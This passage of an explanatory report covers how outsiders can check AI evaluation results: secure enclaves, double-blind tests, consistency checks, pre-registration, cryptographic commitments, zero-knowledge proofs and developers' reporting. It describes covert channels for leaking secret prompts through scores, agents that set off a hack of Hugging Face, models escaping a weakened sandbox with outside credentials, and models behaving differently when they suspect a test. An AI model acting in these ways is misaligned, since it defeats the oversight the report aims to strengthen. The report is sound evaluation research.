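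Dailymotion put a table on a secure server that listed each video's title, tags and how strongly the algorithm recommended it. It gave outside researchers mock data to write their code with, and they explained exactly what the code would calculate. Dailymotion's staff reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Because the researchers never saw the data, the company could skip an extensive legal review. OpenMined ran similar projects with Twitter and LinkedIn. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes another demonstration, in which outsiders queried a non-public training dataset. The same approach could help evaluators check for contamination.

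This freedom means that someone has to read every new program, whereas DataSHIELD's server can check a command instantly. A careless reviewer might approve a program that returns far too much information. The owner can also refuse questions that might embarrass it. Beers and Toner point out that owners had this veto in every OpenMined project up to then, and they suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research. They mention a proposed US law that would have required social media companies to give data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

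### A trial run with secrets on both sides

Dailymotion held all the data, and the researchers had no secrets of their own. In an AI evaluation, both sides often have secrets, and whichever side runs the test on its own computers could normally read the other's. A secure enclave prevents this by encrypting the computer's memory in hardware, so that even the machine's operator can't read it.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial that OpenMined ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, stood in for the institute's tests, so neither side put anything confidential at risk.

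A researcher wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and the questions, then submitted it with policies on what could go in, what could come out and when the code could run. Both organisations reviewed and approved it. The enclave ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. Writing, approving and running the code took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and computing the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. A real evaluation would probably take longer, because this test used five public questions that nobody had reason to object to.

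### How an enclave proves what it is running

An evaluation with real secrets followed in 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the technology behind it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key to encrypt the memory, and it destroys this key when the enclave stops.

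Encrypted memory doesn't keep the evaluator's questions secret if the software inside the enclave sends them to the developer. Both sides therefore need to know what software is running, and they check this through attestation. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware to the evaluation program, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs all the hashes, and each side compares them with the hashes of the software it expects before sending any data.

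A hash alone shows only that the software is some fixed program, not which one. The source code should therefore be public and always compile to exactly the same file, so that anyone can rebuild it and check the hash. If the operator substituted another version, one honest person could expose it by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch.

Attestation covers only what the system hashes. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an enclave system built by Meta that loaded some configuration files after taking the hashes. A malicious insider could have used those files to load harmful code without changing the hashes. The audit found 28 problems, eight of them serious.

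Once two parties trust the software, they can run it on their combined secrets. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Both inspect a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and enter their bank balances. The program outputs who is richer, deletes the balances and stops.

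The same approach could solve the problem of split columns from the first section. The developer could upload its column for mentions of a test to an enclave, and the evaluator could upload its column for broken rules, both with run numbers. The enclave would match the rows and return the four counts of the two-by-two table, from which both sides could calculate the correlation without seeing each other's columns. The program would be a few lines long and contain no trade secrets, so both sides could read all of it.

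### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

A full evaluation is harder because the code can also be secret. The developer's inference code, which runs the model, may reveal how the model works, and the evaluator's code may reveal the evaluator's methods. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. A tool then checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers, and none that can reach the network. This lets each side approve the other's code without seeing all of it.

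The general procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and inference code, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and evaluation code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. The only special power this gives is the ability to switch it off.
3. Each side requests the signed hashes and checks them.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the prompts.
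5. Each side uploads its code and its confidential files over an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reads the visible parts of the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever side, or sides, they agreed on.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it had used this procedure to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, ran the evaluation with prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts, which no model had ever processed, covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts on harmful content in the Singaporean context.

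In the general design, the evaluator receives only aggregate metrics, but in the AVERI test, the evaluator saw the model's outputs. AVERI encrypted and decrypted both the prompts and the outputs, and its staff graded the outputs. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. The test also hid the model's weights from AVERI.

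Only the evaluator had the item-level data, unlike in an ordinary outside test. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale figures, and nobody published a safety score. The test is good evidence that two organisations can bring a commercial model and a secret benchmark together in an enclave, but it provides no evidence about how well this works when only summaries leave the enclave.

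### What the pilot couldn't guarantee

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Rebuilding Gemini's inference code entirely from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering work, so some proprietary code remained. AVERI knew it could neither inspect this code nor restrict it to the approved list, and accepted that. Outsiders also can't reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system, because Google's private signing keys go into each one. Google's own services both sign and verify the attestation report.

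These gaps are more serious because Google was both the cloud provider in this test and the company AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against them. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent, though much less than in a test through Google's ordinary interface.

The slowdown from using an enclave was a minor obstacle. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, based on measurements by the chip manufacturer NVIDIA. That figure applies only to graphics processors that support enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves that cost 2.2 times as much as running the model on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics processor. The Gemini test needed only one graphics processor, but the largest models need many,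 and the team has not yet extended the method to encrypted clusters.

Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, as they had in 2024. Standard contracts and reusable code could reduce this work for routine tests. They would help less with the unforeseen questions that make remote analysis attractive, because each needs a new program. For now, the effort may be worthwhile mainly for the most sensitive tests. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to be particularly important for cybersecurity and evaluations by government bodies.

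### Leaks through the results

An enclave controls which program runs, but the program's results can still reveal confidential data. In the example with split columns, the evaluator could upload a false column that singles out one run and learn from the four counts whether the model mentioned a test in that run. This would disclose one of the developer's confidential records even though the memory stays encrypted, the hashes match and both sides have approved the program.

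Hidden code could also leak prompts through the model's answers. The approved list can stop a developer's code from sending prompts over the network, but not from changing those answers. If the developer receives the final score, its code could signal something about the prompts by making the model fail a chosen number of questions. The number of correct answers on a 500-question test has 501 possible values, so it can carry at most 9 bits, or about one letter of text. A developer that received the full outputs could recover entire prompts. In the AVERI test, Google received no outputs, so prompts could have leaked this way only through AVERI's report.

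Enclaves therefore need rules about which results they release, just as DataSHIELD does. The parties can fix the columns before anyone uploads data, set minimum group sizes, and limit how many numbers are released and how many digits each has. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes similar output controls for evaluators who examine a model's internal computations. The program can also add noise before releasing a result, but each new question then uses part of the privacy budget. If ten questions split a total ε of 1 equally, each would get 0.1, which is too little to detect the correlation in the running example.

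Some questions are hard to turn into code, such as whether a model's reasoning shows suspicion in ways that the judge's definition misses. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes placing a trusted language model inside the enclave as an intermediary. It could read the confidential records and answer questions in ordinary language. But a paragraph of text can reveal much more than a count, and a questioner might trick the model into quoting what it has read. If the enclave answered each question with only a yes or no, 20 answers could reveal at most 20 bits.

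## How can readers trust a summary they cannot recompute?

Outsiders who never see the 1,000 runs have to trust the developer's four counts. The developer might have miscalculated them, published them only because they looked better than its other results, or made them up. Readers can catch many miscalculations with a calculator, but they need outside help to detect selective reporting and invented data.

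### Checks that need only the summary

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 83.6% of 164 programming problems. With 137 correct answers the figure would be 83.5%, and with 138 it would be 84.1%, so no single run could have produced it. In general, a percentage P with one decimal place is possible for n yes/no scores only if some whole number k satisfies

|100k/n − P| ≤ 0.05

Nicholas Brown and James Heathers published this check in 2017 as a way to find errors in psychology papers. They called it GRIM, for granularity-related inconsistency of means.

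The 83.6% comes from an invented table in Miller. It could be an average over repeated runs, but only with at least six runs per problem (823 correct answers out of 984). The table also gives a standard error of 3.2 points. If the scores were independent and yes/no, the average and n would give 2.9. Repeated runs could only lower that figure, though clusters of related problems could raise it. Another table gives the rival model 87.7% and the gap as −3.1 points, but 83.6 − 87.7 is −4.1. A later table has 86.7% instead. Both models are fictional, so these slips do no harm, but a reader can find slips like these without the underlying data.

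GRIM works best on small tests. With 164 problems, only 165 of the 1,001 one-decimal percentages from 0.0 to 100.0 are possible, so GRIM would catch about five in six random typing errors. With 1,000 runs, all 1,001 are possible, so GRIM would catch none.

Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, extend the idea to 20 scores calculated from a two-by-two table, including the Pearson correlation. Their basic method tries every possible set of inner counts. If no set reproduces all the published figures within rounding, either the figures or the description of the test must be wrong. In the running example, with totals of 300 and 120, the correlation is −0.114 if 19 runs do both, −0.107 if 20 do and −0.101 if 21 do, so a published correlation of −0.110 would be impossible.

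Fazekas and Kovács applied an earlier version of their test to more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in images of the retina. They concluded that most of the papers ranked methods by figures that were not directly comparable, although all the papers used the same images.

A correlation matrix has to pass another check. Any weighted sum of columns has a variance of at least zero, which is equivalent to the matrix having no negative eigenvalues. Suppose an owner reports that score x correlates at 0.9 with both y and z, but that y and z correlate at only 0.5. If every column has a variance of 1, the variance of y + z − 1.8x is

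1 + 1 + 3.24 + 2(0.5) − 3.6(0.9) − 3.6(0.9) = −0.24

Readers can check whether a published correlation matrix has a negative eigenvalue, which is impossible if every correlation was calculated exactly from the same complete set of runs. The check is weak when correlations are small. In the running example, the correlations of 0.4 and −0.3 with difficulty would allow any correlation from −0.99 to 0.75 between mentioning a test and breaking a rule. A negative eigenvalue can also have an innocent cause, such as rounding, or missing values that led the owner to calculate each correlation from different runs.

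These exact checks don't work once privacy noise is added. A noisy count can be 21.3, and a noisy covariance matrix can have negative eigenvalues, even if the owner made no mistakes. Readers can still look for errors much larger than the noise. The noisy table for ε = 1 in the earlier example adds up to 1,002.2 instead of 1,000, which is well within the expected error, but a total of 1,050 would not be. If the owner adjusts the noisy numbers to make them consistent before publishing, the adjusted numbers will pass the exact checks whether or not the original counts were right.

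Exact numbers can be internally consistent and still be wrong. In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same open model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that Singapore's first result was 89.9%, while the other two got 94.8% and 96.4%. The institutes couldn't tell from the percentages why they disagreed, but by sharing code and output logs they discovered that they had set different length limits and extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected result was 96.2%. If only Singapore had run the test, nobody would have had a reason to look for an error.

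### Publishing only the best result

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard let some companies do this and publish only the score they preferred. The ranking would be biased even if every published score were correct, because the highest of several scores is usually partly due to luck.

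To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a 95% margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, but part of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

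A margin of 20 points corresponds to a standard error of about 10, so if a company tested 27 equally good variants, the best score would on average be about 20 points too high. Meta's variants were presumably not all equally good, and choosing a better model is a legitimate use of testing. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their identical-copy experiment is still convincing because it doesn't depend on what any other company did.

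"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of model variants tested privately, and limit how many variants a company can test at once.

Correlations leave even more room for selective reporting. The developer in the running example could publish the correlation of −0.107 and suggest that suspicion makes the model behave better, or publish the partial correlation of about 0.01 and suggest that it makes no difference. Both figures are correct. Releasing the full covariance matrix would remove this choice, but the developer would still have chosen the judge's cutoff, the runs to exclude and the test to report. If it tested 20 independent correlations whose true values were all zero, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

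The choice of prompt also affects scores. When the three institutes tested the same model on SQuAD2.0, a reading test, they got scores of 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7. The American team let the model reason before answering and spent extra time improving the prompt. An evaluator who tried all three approaches could honestly report any of these scores.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggests that pre-registration and an agreement on how to report negative results would help. To pre-register a study, researchers publish their hypothesis, data rules and planned analysis before they see the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered these interpretations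 in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried.

A registration date alone is weak evidence in this field. A developer can run an experiment privately in an afternoon, see which analysis gives the best result, and then register that analysis as if they had chosen it beforehand. This is much easier than secretly running a clinical trial twice.

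One solution is to register an analysis for models that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) first tested 14 existing models in 11 configurations. On 25 March 2026 it registered its full procedure and a rule for which future models would qualify. The first model to qualify, Grok 4.20, provided the confirmatory test, and the paper treated five later ones as exploratory follow-ups. The researchers could not have seen the results before registering, because they had no access to those models. A developer has early access to its own next model, so this method works better for outside researchers.

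Someone other than the developer needs to withhold the results. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) describes a protocol for auditing AI systems that do research, in which the evaluator keeps the final scores sealed until a registered rule has selected the result to be judged. The protocol also limits the total risk of false positives and counts every audit toward that limit, including unfinished ones. If the limit were 5% and the evaluator planned ten audits, each could be allotted 0.5%. A developer who abandoned an unfavourable audit would still use up its 0.5%, and a second attempt would use up more of the limit.

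### Committing to the data

Publishing a plan can reveal what an evaluation measures, which the evaluator may want to hide. The evaluator can avoid this by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the plan instead. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) defines a commitment by two properties: it reveals nothing about its content (hiding), and its maker can't later open it to show different content (binding).

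A simple commitment uses a hash, the short fingerprint described earlier. The evaluator adds a long random string to the plan, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. After the test, the evaluator releases the plan and the string, and anyone can recompute the hash. Without the random string, an outsider could find a committed two-by-two table for 1,000 runs by hashing all of the roughly 168 million possible tables.

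The same method works for data. A developer can commit to each row of its record before anyone chooses an analysis, so that it can't quietly change the rows afterwards. But a commitment doesn't show that the rows were true to begin with. *MemStrata* (2026), a paper on AI memory systems, points out that hashes and signatures can't stop someone from inventing a run or choosing favourable results beforehand. A developer could also commit to several versions and open only the best. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording commitments to benchmark scores on a blockchain, a public log that nobody can easily rewrite. The log could show how many commitments a developer had made, as long as the developer couldn't make any under other names.

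Commitments become more useful when an auditor then inspects some of the rows. Suppose the developer wants to hide that its model behaves better when it suspects a test. The developer could take 18 of the 100 runs that break a rule without mentioning a test and falsely label them as mentioning one. The correlation would change from −0.107 to about zero, the rule-breaking rate would stay at 12%, and all the arithmetic checks would pass.

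If the developer had committed to the labels and transcripts, an auditor who read 150 randomly chosen runs would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false label. Reading the 38 runs labeled as doing both would be quicker, because they include all 18 false labels. Neither check would catch a developer that also rewrote the 18 transcripts, so the auditor would have to run the model again to look for a discrepancy.

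### Proving that the model produced the result

A zero-knowledge proof can rule out invented answers without revealing the model. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe how a developer could do this:

1. Convert the model into a fixed series of arithmetic operations and publish a hash of its weights.
2. Run the model on each test item and generate a proof that the weights with that hash produced the answer.
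3. Combine these proofs into another one that reveals only the accuracy, or a table of counts, and keeps the answers private.

Readers who check the final proof can confirm that a model with those weights achieved the result, but not that customers get the same model. South and colleagues therefore let a customer challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from weights with the same hash.

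The 2024 system was far too slow for large models. For a language model with only 250,000 parameters, one proof took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte file, although checking it took under three seconds. A written answer needs a separate proof for every token (a word or piece of a word).

Progress since then has been rapid. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 131 seconds for a 512-token text on a model with 13 billion parameters, about 50,000 times as many as in the earlier work. This figure covers the model's main operations, not a complete evaluation. At that speed, 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours one after another, and a developer could manage that for an important result.

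Their protocol also prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test. The auditor first decides how to calculate the score. The developer then commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test texts. Finally, the developer runs the committed model on those texts and proves that the score is correct.

The proof covers the weights, the model's architecture, the texts and the score, but not how the developer trained the model or on what data. Liang and colleagues use a version of the weights rounded to whole numbers, which might behave slightly differently from the original. The developer sees the test texts, so an evaluator who wants to keep its questions secret can use each question only once.

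The scores that Liang and colleagues consider come mostly from the probabilities a model gives to a fixed text. The running example would be harder to prove, because the model writes long outputs and a judge model then labels them. A full proof would have to cover the judge too. It would also need to fix the random numbers the model uses to pick its words, or the developer could repeat the test until it liked the counts and prove only the last attempt. The auditor could supply the random numbers after the developer has committed to the weights.

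Proving that the four counts match 1,000 committed rows would take much less computation, because it only involves adding up labels. But the proof would be just as valid if the rows were invented. For long outputs, attestation by a secure enclave is a practical alternative if readers trust the hardware.

None of these methods can fix a bad test. If the judge misses most mentions of testing, a zero-knowledge proof will confirm that the developer correctly calculated a misleading number. South and colleagues accept that their proofs are "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

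### Auditors who can read everything

An auditor with access to the raw data can find problems that cryptography can't, such as a judge that mislabels outputs or a task that the model misunderstood. The auditor can also recalculate every number. Readers then have to trust that the developer showed the auditor everything and let the auditor report what they found.

Auditors may not receive complete records. In 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated an incident in which autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), they noticed gaps in the transcripts they had received, and they got a more complete set only on the last visit. A less careful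 auditor might have missed the gaps and calculated accurate statistics from an incomplete record.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood said they also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They praised the access they eventually got. They also said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about what to write and redact.

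The Reuters article of 13 October 2026 was mainly about who decides what evaluators may publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to competitors. One person said Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

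Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

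The companies' terms still differ after these replies. Under Anthropic's terms for new evaluators, readers can't tell whether an unfavourable result went unpublished, whereas under OpenAI's they can at least learn that something important is missing. But Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind AI companies already use, that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. What evaluators can publish under such a contract therefore depends on what counts as confidential, and another person told Reuters that information about a model's risks can overlap with what companies consider trade secrets.

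On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. Thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

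thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Another of the assessors, Transluce, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Summary statistics could avoid some of these arguments. Before testing, an assessor and a developer could agree to publish a fixed set of counts, whatever the results. The developer would then find it hard to justify redacting an unfavourable count as a trade secret.

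## What do developers publish now, and what would a minimal release add?

AI developers mostly publish averages. Some add a sample size, the number of repeated runs or a confidence interval, but far fewer publish numbers that relate two features of the same run. Most of the published figures appear in model cards or system cards, where developers describe a new model's tests and risks.

### Changes without levels

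Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) is the model card for a small, inexpensive model. It gives percentage scores for capability tests, such as 54.2% on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. For five internal safety tests, it gives only the change from an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Test | Change in percentage points | Better direction |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety | −8.14 | Lower |
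| Multilingual safety | −0.92 | Lower |
| Image-to-text safety | 0 | Lower |
| Tone of refusals | +3.04 | Higher |
| Unjustified refusals | +5.32 | Lower |

Google DeepMind doesn't state either model's score, the number of prompts or a standard error. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell how large an improvement is relative to the old model's score. A fall of 8.14 points would eliminate about four fifths of the violations if 10% of the old model's answers violated the text safety policies, but about a sixth if 50% did.

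Without the number of prompts, outsiders can't tell whether a change is real. Suppose each model violated the multilingual policies in about 5% of 1,000 answers. The standard error of the gap would be about 1 point, so chance could easily explain the fall of 0.92 points. With 100,000 answers each, the standard error would be 0.1 points. Outsiders can infer little about the sample size from the two decimal places, because a fall of 8.14 points could come from seven fewer violations on as few as 86 prompts.

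Outsiders also can't add the model to a table of safety scores and correlate those scores with capability across models. Adding up the changes from successive cards wouldn't recover the scores, because Google DeepMind improved the tests and warns against comparisons with earlier cards.

Google DeepMind attributes the rise in unjustified refusals to greater caution on sensitive topics. This explanation is plausible, and a breakdown by topic could test it. If it is right, refusals should have risen most on the topics where violations fell most. Google DeepMind staff also reviewed flagged answers and found that they were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. Without knowing what share were false positives, outsiders can't tell how much of the 8.14-point improvement reflects fewer false positives.

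Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) explains how the company tested the capabilities of a related model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google averaged the scores on SWE-Bench Pro and on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, over five runs. The document gives no standard errors or reliabilities, so readers can't tell how much random variation remains after averaging. Most of the scores for competitors' models come from the competitors' own reports, so a gap between two models may partly reflect different test set-ups.

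### Sample sizes and intervals

Anthropic has given sample sizes for some of its safety tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1.

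If the scenarios are independent and every model attempted each one once, the standard error for Mythos 5.2 is about 0.4 points. Its lead over Opus 5.5 could easily be chance. Its lead over Sonnet 5.5 is about three standard errors, and its improvement over Mythos 5.1 is almost certainly not chance.

Readers can also see from a count that a sample is small. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes a biology exercise in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. That share is 81%, with a 95% interval from about 57% to 93%, which readers could not have calculated from the percentage alone.

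The same post shows how a published interval helps outsiders challenge a conclusion. Anthropic said it believed that using the model internally did not double the speed of its AI research and development. A doubling would have crossed one of its risk thresholds. The estimated speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits gave 2 or more. thezvi points out that these figures don't rule out a doubling. The estimate of 1.88 alone would have looked safely below the threshold. The day after the model's release, Anthropic acknowledged in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

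### Test awareness and behaviour

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The rates of suspicion and escape don't show whether the model escaped less often when it suspected a test. The escape rate implies that the model escaped in about 56 scenarios. To calculate the correlation, outsiders need to know how many scenarios contained suspicion in total, and how many of those 56 did.

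In the summary of its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes this relationship in words, saying that test awareness has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Outsiders can't compare that description with their own results without numbers. In the running example, the model broke rules in 6.7% of the runs that mention a test and 14.3% of the others, a gap that some readers might call modest and others large. Anthropic also gives important risk ratings in words. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk that misalignment leads to catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

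At least one system card reports a within-model correlation, though not with test awareness. According to AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic found that Mythos was the only tested model whose task preferences had a statistically significant positive correlation with agency, or how much independence a task allows. But finding a significant correlation in only one model doesn't establish that its correlation differs from the others'. If each correlation has a standard error of 0.10, then 0.25 is significant and 0.15 is not, yet the gap between them could be due to chance. To check whether the models differ, outsiders need each model's correlation and the number of tasks.

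Developers sometimes consider a test too compromised to report in full. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), omits the full results for scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model often said it thought it was being tested. A two-way table of the model's behavior and whether it made such remarks would let readers look separately at the runs without them. Anthropic's objection would still apply to those runs, because it expected the model to be highly aware of the test even when it didn't say so.

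Developers could cross-tabulate behaviour with an internal measure of test awareness, as well as with the suspicion a model states. In *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's notes on the Claude Mythos Preview card describe an analysis of the model's internal computations, which found that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite.

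### Loss curves released for comparison

In November 2026, OpenAI published summary numbers that it had kept secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives each model's loss on held-out code from the company's own codebase, measured after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI acknowledges that the figures help competitors see where it stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. It proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

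Outsiders quickly analyzed the losses. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to them, using only one loss and one date per model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. They couldn't rule out every problem with the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) reports critics' concerns that the held-out dataset is small and that models split text into tokens differently, which could affect the curve's shape.

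Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argues that loss is useful for forecasting but misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches them to solve problems and write code. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, lists many of the figures. They include scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

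| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Readers can correlate the two columns themselves. The correlation is −0.98 across the ten Claude models for which the article gives both figures, and −0.88 across the five OpenAI models. Without GPT-6.2 Astra, the OpenAI correlation is +0.08. The three OpenAI models with almost the same loss differ by 22 points on the AECI, which supports Kaplan's argument. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The strong correlation for Claude is weaker evidence than it appears, because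 both columns improved over the same years.

Researchers should not pool the two companies' models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Even the AECI column is not entirely consistent, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

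Developers also have a reason to distort a number once it is used as a limit. According to 机器之心, Kaplan notes that a developer could make its loss look worse, for instance by changing the end of pretraining, without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer would lose almost no revenue. A release meant for comparison therefore needs a fixed measurement procedure as well as the result.

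Anthropic also released misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models, where lower is better. The scores fall as the pretrained model gets stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 and 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If the strength of the pretrained model made no difference, four scores would still fall in this order one time in 24. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognized the audit. Publishing each model's misalignment scores separately for transcripts with and without signs of awareness would help to test this.

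### Two proposals for better reporting

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, propose a common record for evaluation results. Drawing on 52 papers, they list what evaluators should document in five areas:

1. The design of the test, including its purpose and validity.
2. Preparations before the run, such as scoring rules, held-out questions and checks for contamination.
3. The run itself, including its logs and settings.
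4. Access to the data and later maintenance.
5. Publication, including what others need to replicate the result.

Evaluators can leave fields blank because Reuel and colleagues fear that a compulsory form would discourage people. The record also identifies the exact test behind each score. For example, a reported 0.994 for GPT-5 on MATH is accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as published by Artificial Analysis. The software flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, results that only the developer has reported, and differences between sources.

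The team applied this to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Of the pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the team's 5% threshold about half the time. Better documentation would help explain such differences but wouldn't reveal correlations. For that, evaluators would have to report the number of runs with both features as an extra metric.

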